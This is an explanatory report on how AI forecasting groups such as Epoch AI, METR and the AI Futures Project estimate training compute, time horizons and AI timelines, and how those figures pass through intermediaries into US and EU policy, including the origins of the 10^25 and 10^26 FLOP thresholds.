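# How governments and international bodies use the work of AI forecasting organizations

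## Who produces AI trend data and forecasts, and what do the numbers mean?

AI forecasting organizations are research groups outside government that publish data on AI progress and estimates of where it is heading. Most are small nonprofits. They estimate how much computation goes into training new AI models, measure how long a task AI agents can complete, track the spread of AI chips and data centers, and estimate when future AI systems will arrive or how likely they are. Governments and international bodies use this work in laws, national strategies, hearings and energy plans, largely because the companies that know the true figures seldom publish them. It is easy to confirm that an official document cites one of these groups, but whether the citation changed a decision is usually debatable.

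The figures are also of very different kinds. A minister can receive a count of chips, a test result and an opinion about what will happen in 2028 all in the same form, as a number with a source.

### The groups

Epoch AI's role in AI is roughly that of a national statistics office. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, it started in 2021 with volunteers who collected facts about machine-learning models. It is funded by donations and paid commissions. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts its model database at more than 3,700 systems, the oldest from 1950. Epoch AI also publishes data on chip sales, chip ownership by company, and data centers, which its staff track through satellite images and permit filings. A recent addition covers chip imports by country, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity installed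 since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%. Epoch AI (2026) reported a full-time staff of 21 for 2025. Most of its work is measurement, or estimation where companies don't disclose figures, but it also extrapolates. Its report *AI in 2030* extends trends in compute, power and data to the end of the decade.

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) mainly evaluates AI systems, and forecasting is close to a by-product. It grew out of the evaluations team of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in 2023. METR (2025) divides its work into risk assessment, capabilities and the monitoring of AI behavior, and wants each to inform how companies manage risk and how governments track it. The figure outsiders quote is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an AI agent completes with a stated success rate, usually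 50%. METR has these figures only for models it has had time to test, and it warns readers on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, not to treat them as a complete record of the most capable systems.

METR's assessments of companies get less attention, though a regulator might find them more useful. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other objections, METR said that Anthropic had relied on a survey of model use that was weak evidence about risk because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. A larger investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), followed in November. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from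 it and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

The AI Futures Project relies mostly on judgment. This nonprofit, whose best-known member is the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* and revises its forecasts every few months. In August 2026 it described how it forecasts the arrival of the "Automated Coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's model can estimate a date from METR's time horizons, from how much AI speeds up programmers, or from AI company revenue. Each author decides how much weight to give each method, then adjusts the result for whatever the model leaves out. This is sensible, but it means the final number is one person's opinion, informed by a model.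 Brendan Halstead, for instance, thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%.

Forecasting panels and platforms also report opinions, but they collect them from many people. A panel gathers probabilities from selected people, often subject experts or "superforecasters" with a strong record on geopolitical questions, while a platform such as Metaculus takes answers from anyone and combines them. Their recent record on AI is poor. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as Todd says he did himself. These results are weak evidence about who will be right over the next 18 months, because one surprise in a single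 period can make every cautious forecaster wrong together.

### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures speed, because people write "flops" for both. The distinction matters in law because the EU's AI Act places additional requirements on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros), as Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* notes. If a developer doesn't disclose a model's training compute, someone else has to estimate it.

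Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods. The one Epoch prefers, when it has the information, counts the operations directly:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token in training. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. If the developer runs the same data through the model several times, the tokens count each time. If a model activates only part of its network for each token, only the active parameters count.

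Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU figure.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that a real training run achieves. It is typically 30–50% for large runs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or for each other. Epoch's worked example is ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model. OpenAI disclosed that training took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which can perform 125 trillion operations a second. At 30% utilization, the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch had to assume both the utilization and the number format, which affects the chip's peak speed. At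 50% utilization, the total would be about 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP. Similar gaps in the published information about MedBERT, an older medical model, could change its estimate fourfold.

When a developer discloses neither architecture nor hardware, Epoch sometimes estimates a model's compute from its test scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to estimate the compute that matches the other model's scores. Because these estimates assume a relationship between compute and performance, they can't be used to study that relationship, and Epoch tells users to exclude them from such analyses.

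Epoch labels each record by its likely error, stated as a 90% confidence interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, and covers models whose developers report the compute or enough detail to calculate it. "Likely" means within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" means within a factor of 31. GPT-4 is labeled Speculative because Epoch's estimate relies on secondhand reports about the length of the training run and the hardware. A Speculative estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP has an interval from about 10^24 to nearly 10^27, so it can't by itself show which side of the EU's threshold a model falls on.

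Many of the most important models have no training-compute estimate. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that half the models are missing from the training-compute chart at Our World in Data, the statistics site where she works, and that the missing ones are mostly frontier models. Almost none of the past year's leading models has even a rough estimate. xAI's Grok 4, which dates from July 2025, had the largest training run known to Epoch AI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers have probably done larger runs since then without disclosing enough for anyone to estimate them.

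### Growth rates and doubling times

Writers on AI trends switch freely between yearly growth and doubling time. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, then

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. In the other direction, a doubling time of d months means growth of 2^(12/d) a year. The training compute of notable AI models has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI, which works out at a doubling every 5.6 months. Epoch's headline rounds this to "roughly every six months", and six months would be exactly fourfold a year. Nobody would object to the rounding in a speech. Over ten years, however, the two rates end up a factor of 2.6 apart. Short doubling times are still more sensitive: 3.6 months means about tenfold growth a year, and 2.9 months means more than seventeenfold.

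Epoch has published two doubling times for AI computing capacity that measure different things. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports growth in the total stock of AI chips since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports growth in the amount sold each quarter since 2024. Both can be right, but a hurried reader could mistake the later one for a correction of the earlier one. Epoch also defines "notable" and "frontier" models differently. It calls a model notable if, for example, it advanced the state of the art or had over a million monthly users, and frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

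The measured growth rate also depends on the starting year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) contains three doubling times for the same measure, which are shorter for later starting dates. The table converts all of these rates into both forms.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, notable models | since 2010 | 4.4× | 5.6 months | Epoch AI |
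| Training compute, frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× (90% interval 4–6×) | 5.2 months (4.6–6.0) | Epoch AI |
| Total AI chip capacity | since 2022 | 3.3× | 7.0 months | Emberson |
| AI chip capacity sold per quarter | since 2024 | 2.5× | 9.1 months | You |
| Time horizon of leading AI agents | since 2019 | 3.6× | 196 days | METR |
| Time horizon of leading AI agents | since 2023 | 6.9× | 131 days | METR |
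| Time horizon of leading AI agents | since 2024 | 17× | 89 days | METR |

### Measurement, extrapolation, forecast, scenario

A measurement describes something that already exists, but it can still be imprecise. METR measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729, so the top of the range is more than four times the bottom. Part of the uncertainty comes from a shortage of tasks long enough to challenge the best models, and METR has marked readings above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. METR's capability update for November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the relevant capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

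An extrapolation assumes that a measured rate of growth continues. Extending current trends, Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Grok-3 was the first, in February 2025. These counts include only publicly announced models whose compute Epoch can estimate, so a regulator with access to company records might find a different number even if the trend held. The choice of trend can matter more than the starting measurement. A year of growth from the 320 minutes measured for Opus 4.5 gives about 19 hours on METR's trend since 2019 and about 93 hours on its trend since 2024.

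A probability forecast is its authors' estimate of how likely an event is. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's forecast of November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They also expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI. One outcome can't prove such a probability wrong. Checking whether the events a forecaster calls 40% likely happen about 40% of the time requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and no such record exists for milestones like these.

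The forecast's condition is at least as important as its percentage. The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and since August the AI Futures Project has made all its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. An official deciding whether to slow development is therefore reading a forecast of what happens if nobody does. Citations should also include the forecast's date, because forecasts can change quickly. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

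A scenario describes one possible future in detail, not necessarily the one its authors think most likely. *AI 2027*, the best-known example, contains enough numbers for its authors to check it against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the quantitative measures was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. This kind of comparison shows whether events are ahead of or behind the scenario, but not how likely the rest of it is to happen.

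In practice, one organization's product is often an input to another's. METR's November assessment of Anthropic began by measuring the company's combined score on a set of tests. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the episode, says the score had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR then offered what it called a "guess" that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues turned this into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI, which is about what the arithmetic gives, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is roughly 0.7. That speed-up was the biggest single reason for their new 2027 date, five days after METR published. An adviser who cites METR and the AI Futures Project as separate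 evidence for 2027 is counting the same assessment twice.

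## How do the estimates reach officials?

Direct citation is the easiest route to document. In October 2025 a staff note from the Federal Reserve (2025), the US central bank, put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing at 74%, China's at 14% and the EU's at 4.8%. The note's chart lists Epoch AI among its sources. According to a caveat beside the chart, the data cover an estimated 10–20% of the world total, so the 74% is the American share of the computing clusters Epoch had found. As a global figure, it would be too high if American clusters are easier to find than Chinese ones. That doesn't seem to have distorted it much, since Epoch's later estimate for capacity installed since 2022 is 72%. The citation shows that Federal Reserve economists used Epoch's data, but it isn't evidence that the data influenced the central bank's decisions, because staff notes don't set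 policy.

Governments also pay for research and advice. The partners Epoch names on its website include the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report. Stanford received data on AI models, a joint report on the cost of AI development and an investigation of AI applications. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists DSIT as a client for 2024/25 and describes the work only as "Consultations". Epoch says it prefers to publish its work but can't always do that when it advises governments on sensitive topics. Outsiders therefore know from Epoch that DSIT was a client, but they don't know what the department asked or what it did with the answers.

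The same is true of the EU AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises the largest AI models under the AI Act. Epoch AI's client list includes "Technical Consultations" for the Office in 2026. Epoch's *Work with our experts* also names the Office among current and former clients when describing a retainer service that answers questions within 24 hours. Such advice could easily matter more than a published report, because it arrives while an official is drafting something, but it leaves nothing to cite. One British commission did have a stated product, a short article on generations of AI chips paid for by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research.

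Expert panels and joint authorship bring researchers closer to the drafting. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote a study with three others for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, which also has a pool of outside experts. The study, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), examines what the EU should consider when it uses compute to decide which models to regulate. The Commission states that the contents don't necessarily reflect its position. Epoch also took part in DSIT's first AI Energy Council. A secondment, in which an outside researcher works inside a ministry for some months, would be a closer connection, but Epoch's review of its work in 2025 doesn't mention one.

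In 2025, Epoch AI briefed members of the US Congress at an Aspen Institute conference, congressional staff on Capitol Hill, and the UK government's AI directorate. Unlike testimony at a hearing, a private briefing has no public transcript, so nobody outside the room can check which caveats the officials heard.

### What the intermediaries add and remove

Many officials probably know Epoch's data under Stanford's name. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), relies on Epoch for its statistics on notable models, training compute and much else. Stanford HAI says that policymakers and government agencies around the world use the Index, and a European Commission website for adult education hosts a copy. This is good evidence that the Index is distributed, but only weak evidence that officials use it.

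The AI Index staff add to the raw data by breaking the models down by country and sector, presenting them alongside figures on patents, investment and regulation, and working with Epoch on new analyses. One of these measured the price of a fixed level of performance. Matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on a standard knowledge test cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, a fall of more than 280-fold. The chapter describes this period as about a year and a half, although the two dates are 23 months apart. *AI's great compression* (Buntz, 2025), an article in a research-industry magazine, repeated the figure as "18 months". The error more than doubles the implied annual fall in price, from about 19-fold to about 43-fold.

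The Index also passes on several of Epoch's warnings. Its 2025 edition explains that Epoch selects notable models by hand and may overlook releases from some countries, and that the count of zero academic models for 2024 means only that Epoch had identified none. That edition counted 61 notable models for 2024, down 42% from 105 for 2023, and suggested reasons for the decline, such as larger training runs and more complex technology. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 98 models for 2024, down 18% from 119 for 2023, because Epoch had kept adding to its database. Both editions mention in a footnote that counts can change, but the 2025 edition reported the decline in its main text, where a speechwriter would have found it.

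The Index sometimes keeps error ranges. Epoch projected, with an 80% confidence interval, that AI developers would use up the stock of public training text between 2026 and 2032. The 2025 edition included the dates and the percentage. The 2026 edition kept the dates but replaced the percentage with the phrase "under certain assumptions", so its readers can't tell whether the range covers nearly all the possibilities or only the most likely ones.

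Summaries can also change what a figure refers to. The 2026 edition's list of highlights gives 3.3-fold a year as the growth in global AI computing capacity since 2022, a figure about chips. The overview two pages earlier applies the same number to the "computing power behind these models", which most people would take to mean training compute. An annual report also goes out of date between editions. The 2026 Index used a February 12 copy of Epoch's model database, and anyone waiting for the next edition will have missed the slower growth in chip sales that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October.

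Our World in Data processes the figures less, turning Epoch's database into public charts. Its writers have pointed out that many leading models are missing from the charts.

Think tanks often add policy recommendations to Epoch's analysis. Epoch says it makes none itself and doesn't lobby. Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, relies on Epoch's analysis and hopes to expose policymakers to it. Scharre takes compute for the largest models as doubling every seven months and projects that it could reach 1,000 times GPT-4's by the late 2020s or early 2030s. A thousandfold increase is ten doublings, which would take just under six years at that pace. To allow for a slowdown as training becomes too expensive, he lengthens the doubling time for costs by 1.5 months each year. He says under the chart that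 this assumption is arbitrary. He recommends that governments start building a regulatory framework immediately.

Scharre's CNAS report uses Epoch's data, so agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation, though it may look that way to an official who reads both. Sevilla and other Epoch researchers commented on Scharre's drafts, as did Lennart Heim, who later wrote the Joint Research Centre study with Sevilla. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for Scharre's report and is also Epoch's largest funder. None of this makes the projections wrong, and asking the people who produced the data to check a draft is good practice.

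Other think tanks work in much the same way. RAND, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy all write for officials about compute and advanced AI. GovAI's policy director, Markus Anderljung, told Epoch that Epoch was among the organizations he cites most often. In Germany, the KIRA Center used Epoch's database of computing clusters for a report comparing the country's capacity with the rest of the world's. Philip Fox of KIRA says the report informed conversations with senior policymakers. His account is more specific than most claims of influence, but Epoch collected it in a survey about its own impact, and Fox doesn't say what the policymakers did afterwards.

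In a brief for EU policymakers, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote that AI companies increase their "compute budgets" more than fourfold a year, but cited no source in that sentence. The rate is close to Epoch's estimate for training compute, but "budgets" suggests money. Scharre estimated that the cost of training the largest models grew more slowly than compute, doubling every ten months, or about 2.3-fold a year, because chips were also improving. In another brief, the Centre credits METR with finding that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles every seven months. It omits the 50% success rate that defines the measure, but warns that the trend could stop if data, money or chips run short.

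Parliamentary research services remove more, partly because they write for politicians of every party. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Cloud Computing*, updated in November 2026, attributes the idea that AI improves with more compute to "some AI researchers" and names no forecasting group in its text. Its map of large data centers uses a different dataset, from a publication called Server Country. But it covers the bills that define an AI data center by its power demand, at thresholds from 20 to 100 megawatts, and lists what Congress could do, neither of which Epoch provides.

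### Following one number

The growth rate of training compute is a convenient figure to trace because many people have repeated it. Epoch AI published the estimate in 2024, and Stanford used Epoch's database for the AI Index the next April. Stanford HAI (2025) repeated the Index's version in a shorter brief for policymakers, as did Waters (2025) in *Stanford 2025 AI Index Reports Surge in Adoption, Investment, and Global Impact*, an article for an education-technology magazine. Buntz gave a different rate. The official document at the end of the table is *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers.

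| Where | Date | Wording | Error range | Source credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Data to May 2024 | Notable models, "about 4.1x/year" since 2010 | 3.7–4.6× (90%) | Its own database |
| Stanford HAI, full Index | April 2025 | Notable models, doubling "roughly every five months" | None | Epoch in the text; "new research" in the highlights |
| Stanford HAI, policy brief | 2025 | Notable models, "approximately every five months" | None | Epoch, under a chart |
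| Waters | April 9, 2025 | "training compute doubles every five months" | None | The AI Index |
| Buntz | April 12, 2025 | Largest training runs, "roughly every 3–4 months" | None | The AI Index, as the article's subject |
| Epoch AI | September 2025 | Notable models, "roughly every six months" (4.4×) | None in the summary | Its own database |
| Council of Economic Advisers | January 2026 | "many of these metrics are doubling every few months" | None | None in the sentence |

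The estimate lost the most information at the first step, from Epoch to Stanford's AI Index. Epoch's estimate of 4.1-fold growth a year means a doubling every 5.9 months, with an interval of 5.5 to 6.4 months. The AI Index reported a doubling every five months, which is outside that interval and equals 5.3-fold growth a year. Over five years, Epoch's rate gives growth of about 1,160-fold and the AI Index's gives 4,096-fold. Stanford may not have made a mistake, since it worked from a March 2025 copy of the database and Epoch's estimates change as its staff add models. But the Index gave no yearly rate or interval beside the five months, so readers couldn't tell whether the trend had sped up or someone had rounded the figure.

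Epoch's 2024 analysis also included a second estimate, which all the later versions left out. It put growth since February 2022 at 4.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 11.8, which means a doubling time of anywhere from about three and a half months to more than twenty. A government planning for the next few years presumably cares more about the recent trend than about the average since 2010, and Epoch's data on that trend were compatible with either a sharp slowdown or a sharp acceleration.

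The press versions changed the meaning as well as the precision. Waters dropped "notable", so a reader could take the sentence to be about all AI training. Buntz gave a doubling time of three to four months for the largest runs, which means 8- to 16-fold growth a year. An official who read both articles, published three days apart about the same report, would get very different ideas of how fast AI training was growing.

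The White House paper's wording is loose enough to fit almost any of these rates. The Council's economists use the sentence to introduce measures of investment, performance and adoption together, and it would fit METR's time horizons as well as it fits training compute. It resembles the five-month figure, but nothing else connects the two. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for digital technologies, is more specific, but its figures are no easier to trace from the main text. One sentence states that the price-performance of AI chips doubles about every two years and that the compute needed for image classification halves every nine months, without naming a research group.

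### Does any of it change a decision?

In a 1979 article, Carol Weiss, who studied how the US government used social research, described seven models of what "using" research can mean. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarizes them. Most claims about the use of AI forecasts fit three of these models: research can decide a question, change how officials think, or support a decision they have already made.

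Weiss thought officials rarely decided a question on the basis of research. To do so, they need a well-defined decision to make, the authority to make it, and a gap in their information that research can fill. The findings also have to be clear, arrive on time and not conflict with strong political interests. She wrote that it was "wildly optimistic" to expect this of commissioned studies in general. When studies did have a direct effect, it was usually on narrow, low-level decisions.

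A forecast decided a rule if a different estimate would have led to a different rule. Showing this would take drafts from before and after officials received the forecast, or a calculation in which the figure determined the result. Epoch's funding page gives a hypothetical example in which Epoch estimates how many developers a compute threshold would cover and points out that keeping the number small means raising the threshold. The case for influence would be strong if a ministry's early draft had a low threshold, and officials raised it after seeing Epoch's estimate and recorded the estimate as their reason.

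Weiss called the gradual effect on officials' thinking "enlightenment" and considered it the usual way that social research influences policy. Conaway, whose career has been in connecting research with policy, agrees that it is probably far more common than direct influence. An official may come to think of AI progress as something that doubles, or of compute as something a government can count, without remembering where the idea came from. Evidence of this would be a change over several years in officials' vocabulary and the questions they ask, supported by interviews. Even then, it is hard to credit one group, because AI companies also talk about compute constantly. Weiss also warned that enlightenment spreads wrong generalizations along with right ones, and that sensational findings tend to crowd out important ones.

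When officials have already taken a position, they use research to defend it. The best evidence of this political use is that the decision came before the citation. Political use is also suggested when officials cite only the most convenient of several estimates, or keep using an old one after it has been revised. Weiss saw some value in such use, because research has a better chance of affecting the outcome when partisans argue for it, even if it never changed their own minds.

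The consultations and the Joint Research Centre study may also have involved "process use". The William T. Grant Foundation's *Questions / Using Research* uses this term for cases where people change how they think or work by taking part in research, whatever its findings. For example, DSIT's staff might have learned from Epoch how to estimate a model's compute but never quoted an Epoch figure.

Epoch counted 107 notable mentions in the media and in reports in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. That is a reasonable measure of how widely people read its work, but readers can't tell from a citation whether the figure influenced a decision or was added to support one made the year before. The count also misses some uses of Epoch's work and can overstate others. It would leave out a briefing that changed a minister's mind, or an official who credits Stanford for Epoch's data, but it could rise by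 five if five documents copy the same sentence from the AI Index and credit Epoch.

The White House paper could be an example of either enlightenment or political use. It argues from the growth rates that future AI will probably be very different from today's, which suggests that the trend data shaped how the White House economists see the subject. But it also quotes the president's declaration that America will win the AI race, and ends by reviewing the actions he is already taking. One would have to see the drafts or ask the economists to learn whether they started from the data or from the president's policy.

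## Where did the compute thresholds in US and EU rules come from?

A public official draft of the EU AI Act from late November 2023 set the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the figure President Joe Biden had used in an executive order four weeks earlier. Nine days later, the EU threshold was 10^25 FLOP. Public estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, the leading model at the time, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. By those estimates, the change brought a model people were already using under the strictest rules, which would otherwise have applied only to models nobody had trained yet. Neither the Act nor the order explains its number. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) found the same gap in every policy that used such a threshold.

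### What the thresholds triggered

*Executive Order 14110*, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, covered "dual-use foundation models". According to *The AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the definition includes broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters, and strong performance, or the potential for it, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Nobody could judge that last part from a model's specifications, so Biden told the Commerce Department to work out technical criteria. Until it did, the order set the threshold at more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

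A developer above the threshold didn't need a license, but it had to tell the government about its training plans and how it protected the model's weights (the trained parameters) from theft. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get the model to do harm.

The AI Act's threshold has heavier consequences. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which makes it a systemic-risk model. According to the European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. These duties have applied since August 2025, including to open-source models.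 A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, for instance because it has many users.

In July 2025 the Commission added a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a guide to which models count as general-purpose. Its draft guidelines had used 10^22, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

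### Why 10^26?

Officials explained the purpose of the US threshold but not how they had calculated it. A senior administration official said it would "not catch any system currently on the market" and was aimed at the next generation of models, CIO Dive reported. The trade publication MeriTalk ran a longer version of the remarks, in which the official added that the threshold wouldn't affect systems trained by graduate students or professors. The White House evidently wanted a number above GPT-4 and beyond academic budgets, but low enough for the next models to reach.

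That number had appeared three months earlier in an appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), which suggested that regulators could exempt models trained with less than, say, 10^26 FLOP. A footnote used cost data from Epoch AI and one other source to estimate that a training run of that size would cost close to $100 million or more in compute alone. A developer with that much to spend could presumably afford to comply. The paper presented the threshold as one option and made no definite recommendation. It also warned that as algorithms improved, models below a fixed threshold would become more likely to have dangerous capabilities.

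Researchers had used Epoch's data to price a 10^26 threshold before the White House adopted one. The White House may have taken the number from them, but this is an inference, and the match is weaker evidence than it looks. 10^26 is the first power of ten above GPT-4's estimated compute, so anyone who wanted a round number just beyond the existing models would have arrived at it. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called the threshold arbitrary. Officials needed some idea of how much compute the leading models had used in order to say that none had reached 10^26. They could have used Epoch's published estimates or asked the leading companies, with which the White House had negotiated safety commitments that summer.

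Press explanations of the order cite Epoch's data openly. Two days after Biden signed it, *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023) reported in TIME that no model had yet reached the threshold, and gave Epoch's compute estimate for GPT-4 as a comparison. The estimate is less certain than such comparisons suggest, because Epoch rates it Speculative, with an error range wide enough that GPT-4 could have been below the EU's threshold or above the American one.

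### Why did the EU move to 10^25?

EU lawmakers were still arguing about general-purpose models as the final negotiations approached. Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes the subject as one of the most contentious and heavily lobbied of the "trilogue", the three-way talks between the European Parliament, the Council of member states and the Commission. In October 2023, Google's lobbying paper *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* opposed any threshold based on compute. France, Germany and Italy didn't support the approach of Spain, then chairing the Council, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*.

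On November 28, Spain sent the other governments a compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Under this text, a model above 10^26 FLOP would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU could also be placed in the systemic-risk class, and the Commission could update both thresholds as algorithms and hardware improved. The document doesn't explain the choice of 10^26. The most obvious explanation is that it was copied from the American order, but it was also the top of the range under discussion, which The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives as 10^21 to 10^26.

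The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, wrote this memo for policymakers just before the final talks. The memo is the clearest documented example of Epoch's data entering the EU debate. Its staff drew on Epoch's database, OpenAI's published documents and interviews with experts. They counted no models above 10^26 FLOP, two between 10^25 and 10^26 (one of them unconfirmed), and eight between 10^24 and 10^25. They also calculated that complying with Parliament's strict version of the rules would cost 1.34% of the investment in a model at 10^24 FLOP and 0.07% at 10^26. They recommended binding requirements for models from 10^24 FLOP upward.

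By December 7 the negotiators had provisionally agreed on 10^25, according to a compromise document seen by the news site Euractiv and summarized in Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). The number of business users had become one of several criteria in an annex. The Future Society's memo may have contributed, since its readers could see that a threshold of 10^26 would cover no existing model. But the evidence for this is mostly the timing, and ordinary bargaining could also have produced 10^25, which is halfway in powers of ten between Spain's figure and The Future Society's.

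The Commission gave a partial explanation on December 11, three days after the political deal. An official told journalists at a briefing that the threshold was meant to capture, roughly, the current frontier models, according to TechCrunch. But the Commission also said that lawmakers hadn't discussed whether it applied to particular models such as GPT-4 or Google's Gemini. Companies would have to work that out for themselves, as Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act* also reported, drawing on TechCrunch.

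To set a threshold that captured the frontier models, negotiators probably needed some idea of how much compute those models had used. The official said the scientific literature associated numbers of this size with the most advanced models. OpenAI hadn't disclosed GPT-4's training compute, and much of the public literature on training compute relied on Epoch, so Epoch probably influenced the threshold even if nobody in the negotiations mentioned it. If public estimates had put GPT-4 at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a threshold of 10^25 would have missed it, and negotiators who wanted to capture the frontier would have needed a lower one. But this reasoning applies to public estimates in general, and the official didn't name Epoch.

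The Commission later cited a 2024 Epoch study when explaining the threshold, saying in its questions and answers that training a model at that level costs tens of millions of euros. Negotiators had settled on 10^25 in December 2023, so the study can't have influenced the choice.

### Later uses of 10^26

Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day in office, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), but legislators and regulators had already begun to reuse the order's compute threshold.

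| Rule | Compute trigger | Main effect | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million | Safety testing and safeguards | Vetoed September 2024 |
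| US AI Diffusion rule | 10^26 operations or more | Export licenses for the weights of closed models | Commerce Department announced its rescission in May 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Published safety information, incident reports | Signed September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Safety plans, incident reports | Signed December 2025 |

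*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that California's legislature passed SB 1047 but the governor vetoed it. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, defended its 10^26 threshold by saying that it excluded models already known to be unable to cause critical harm, according to *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, a September 2024 Associated Press story published by KSL. His argument was close to the White House's original reasoning.

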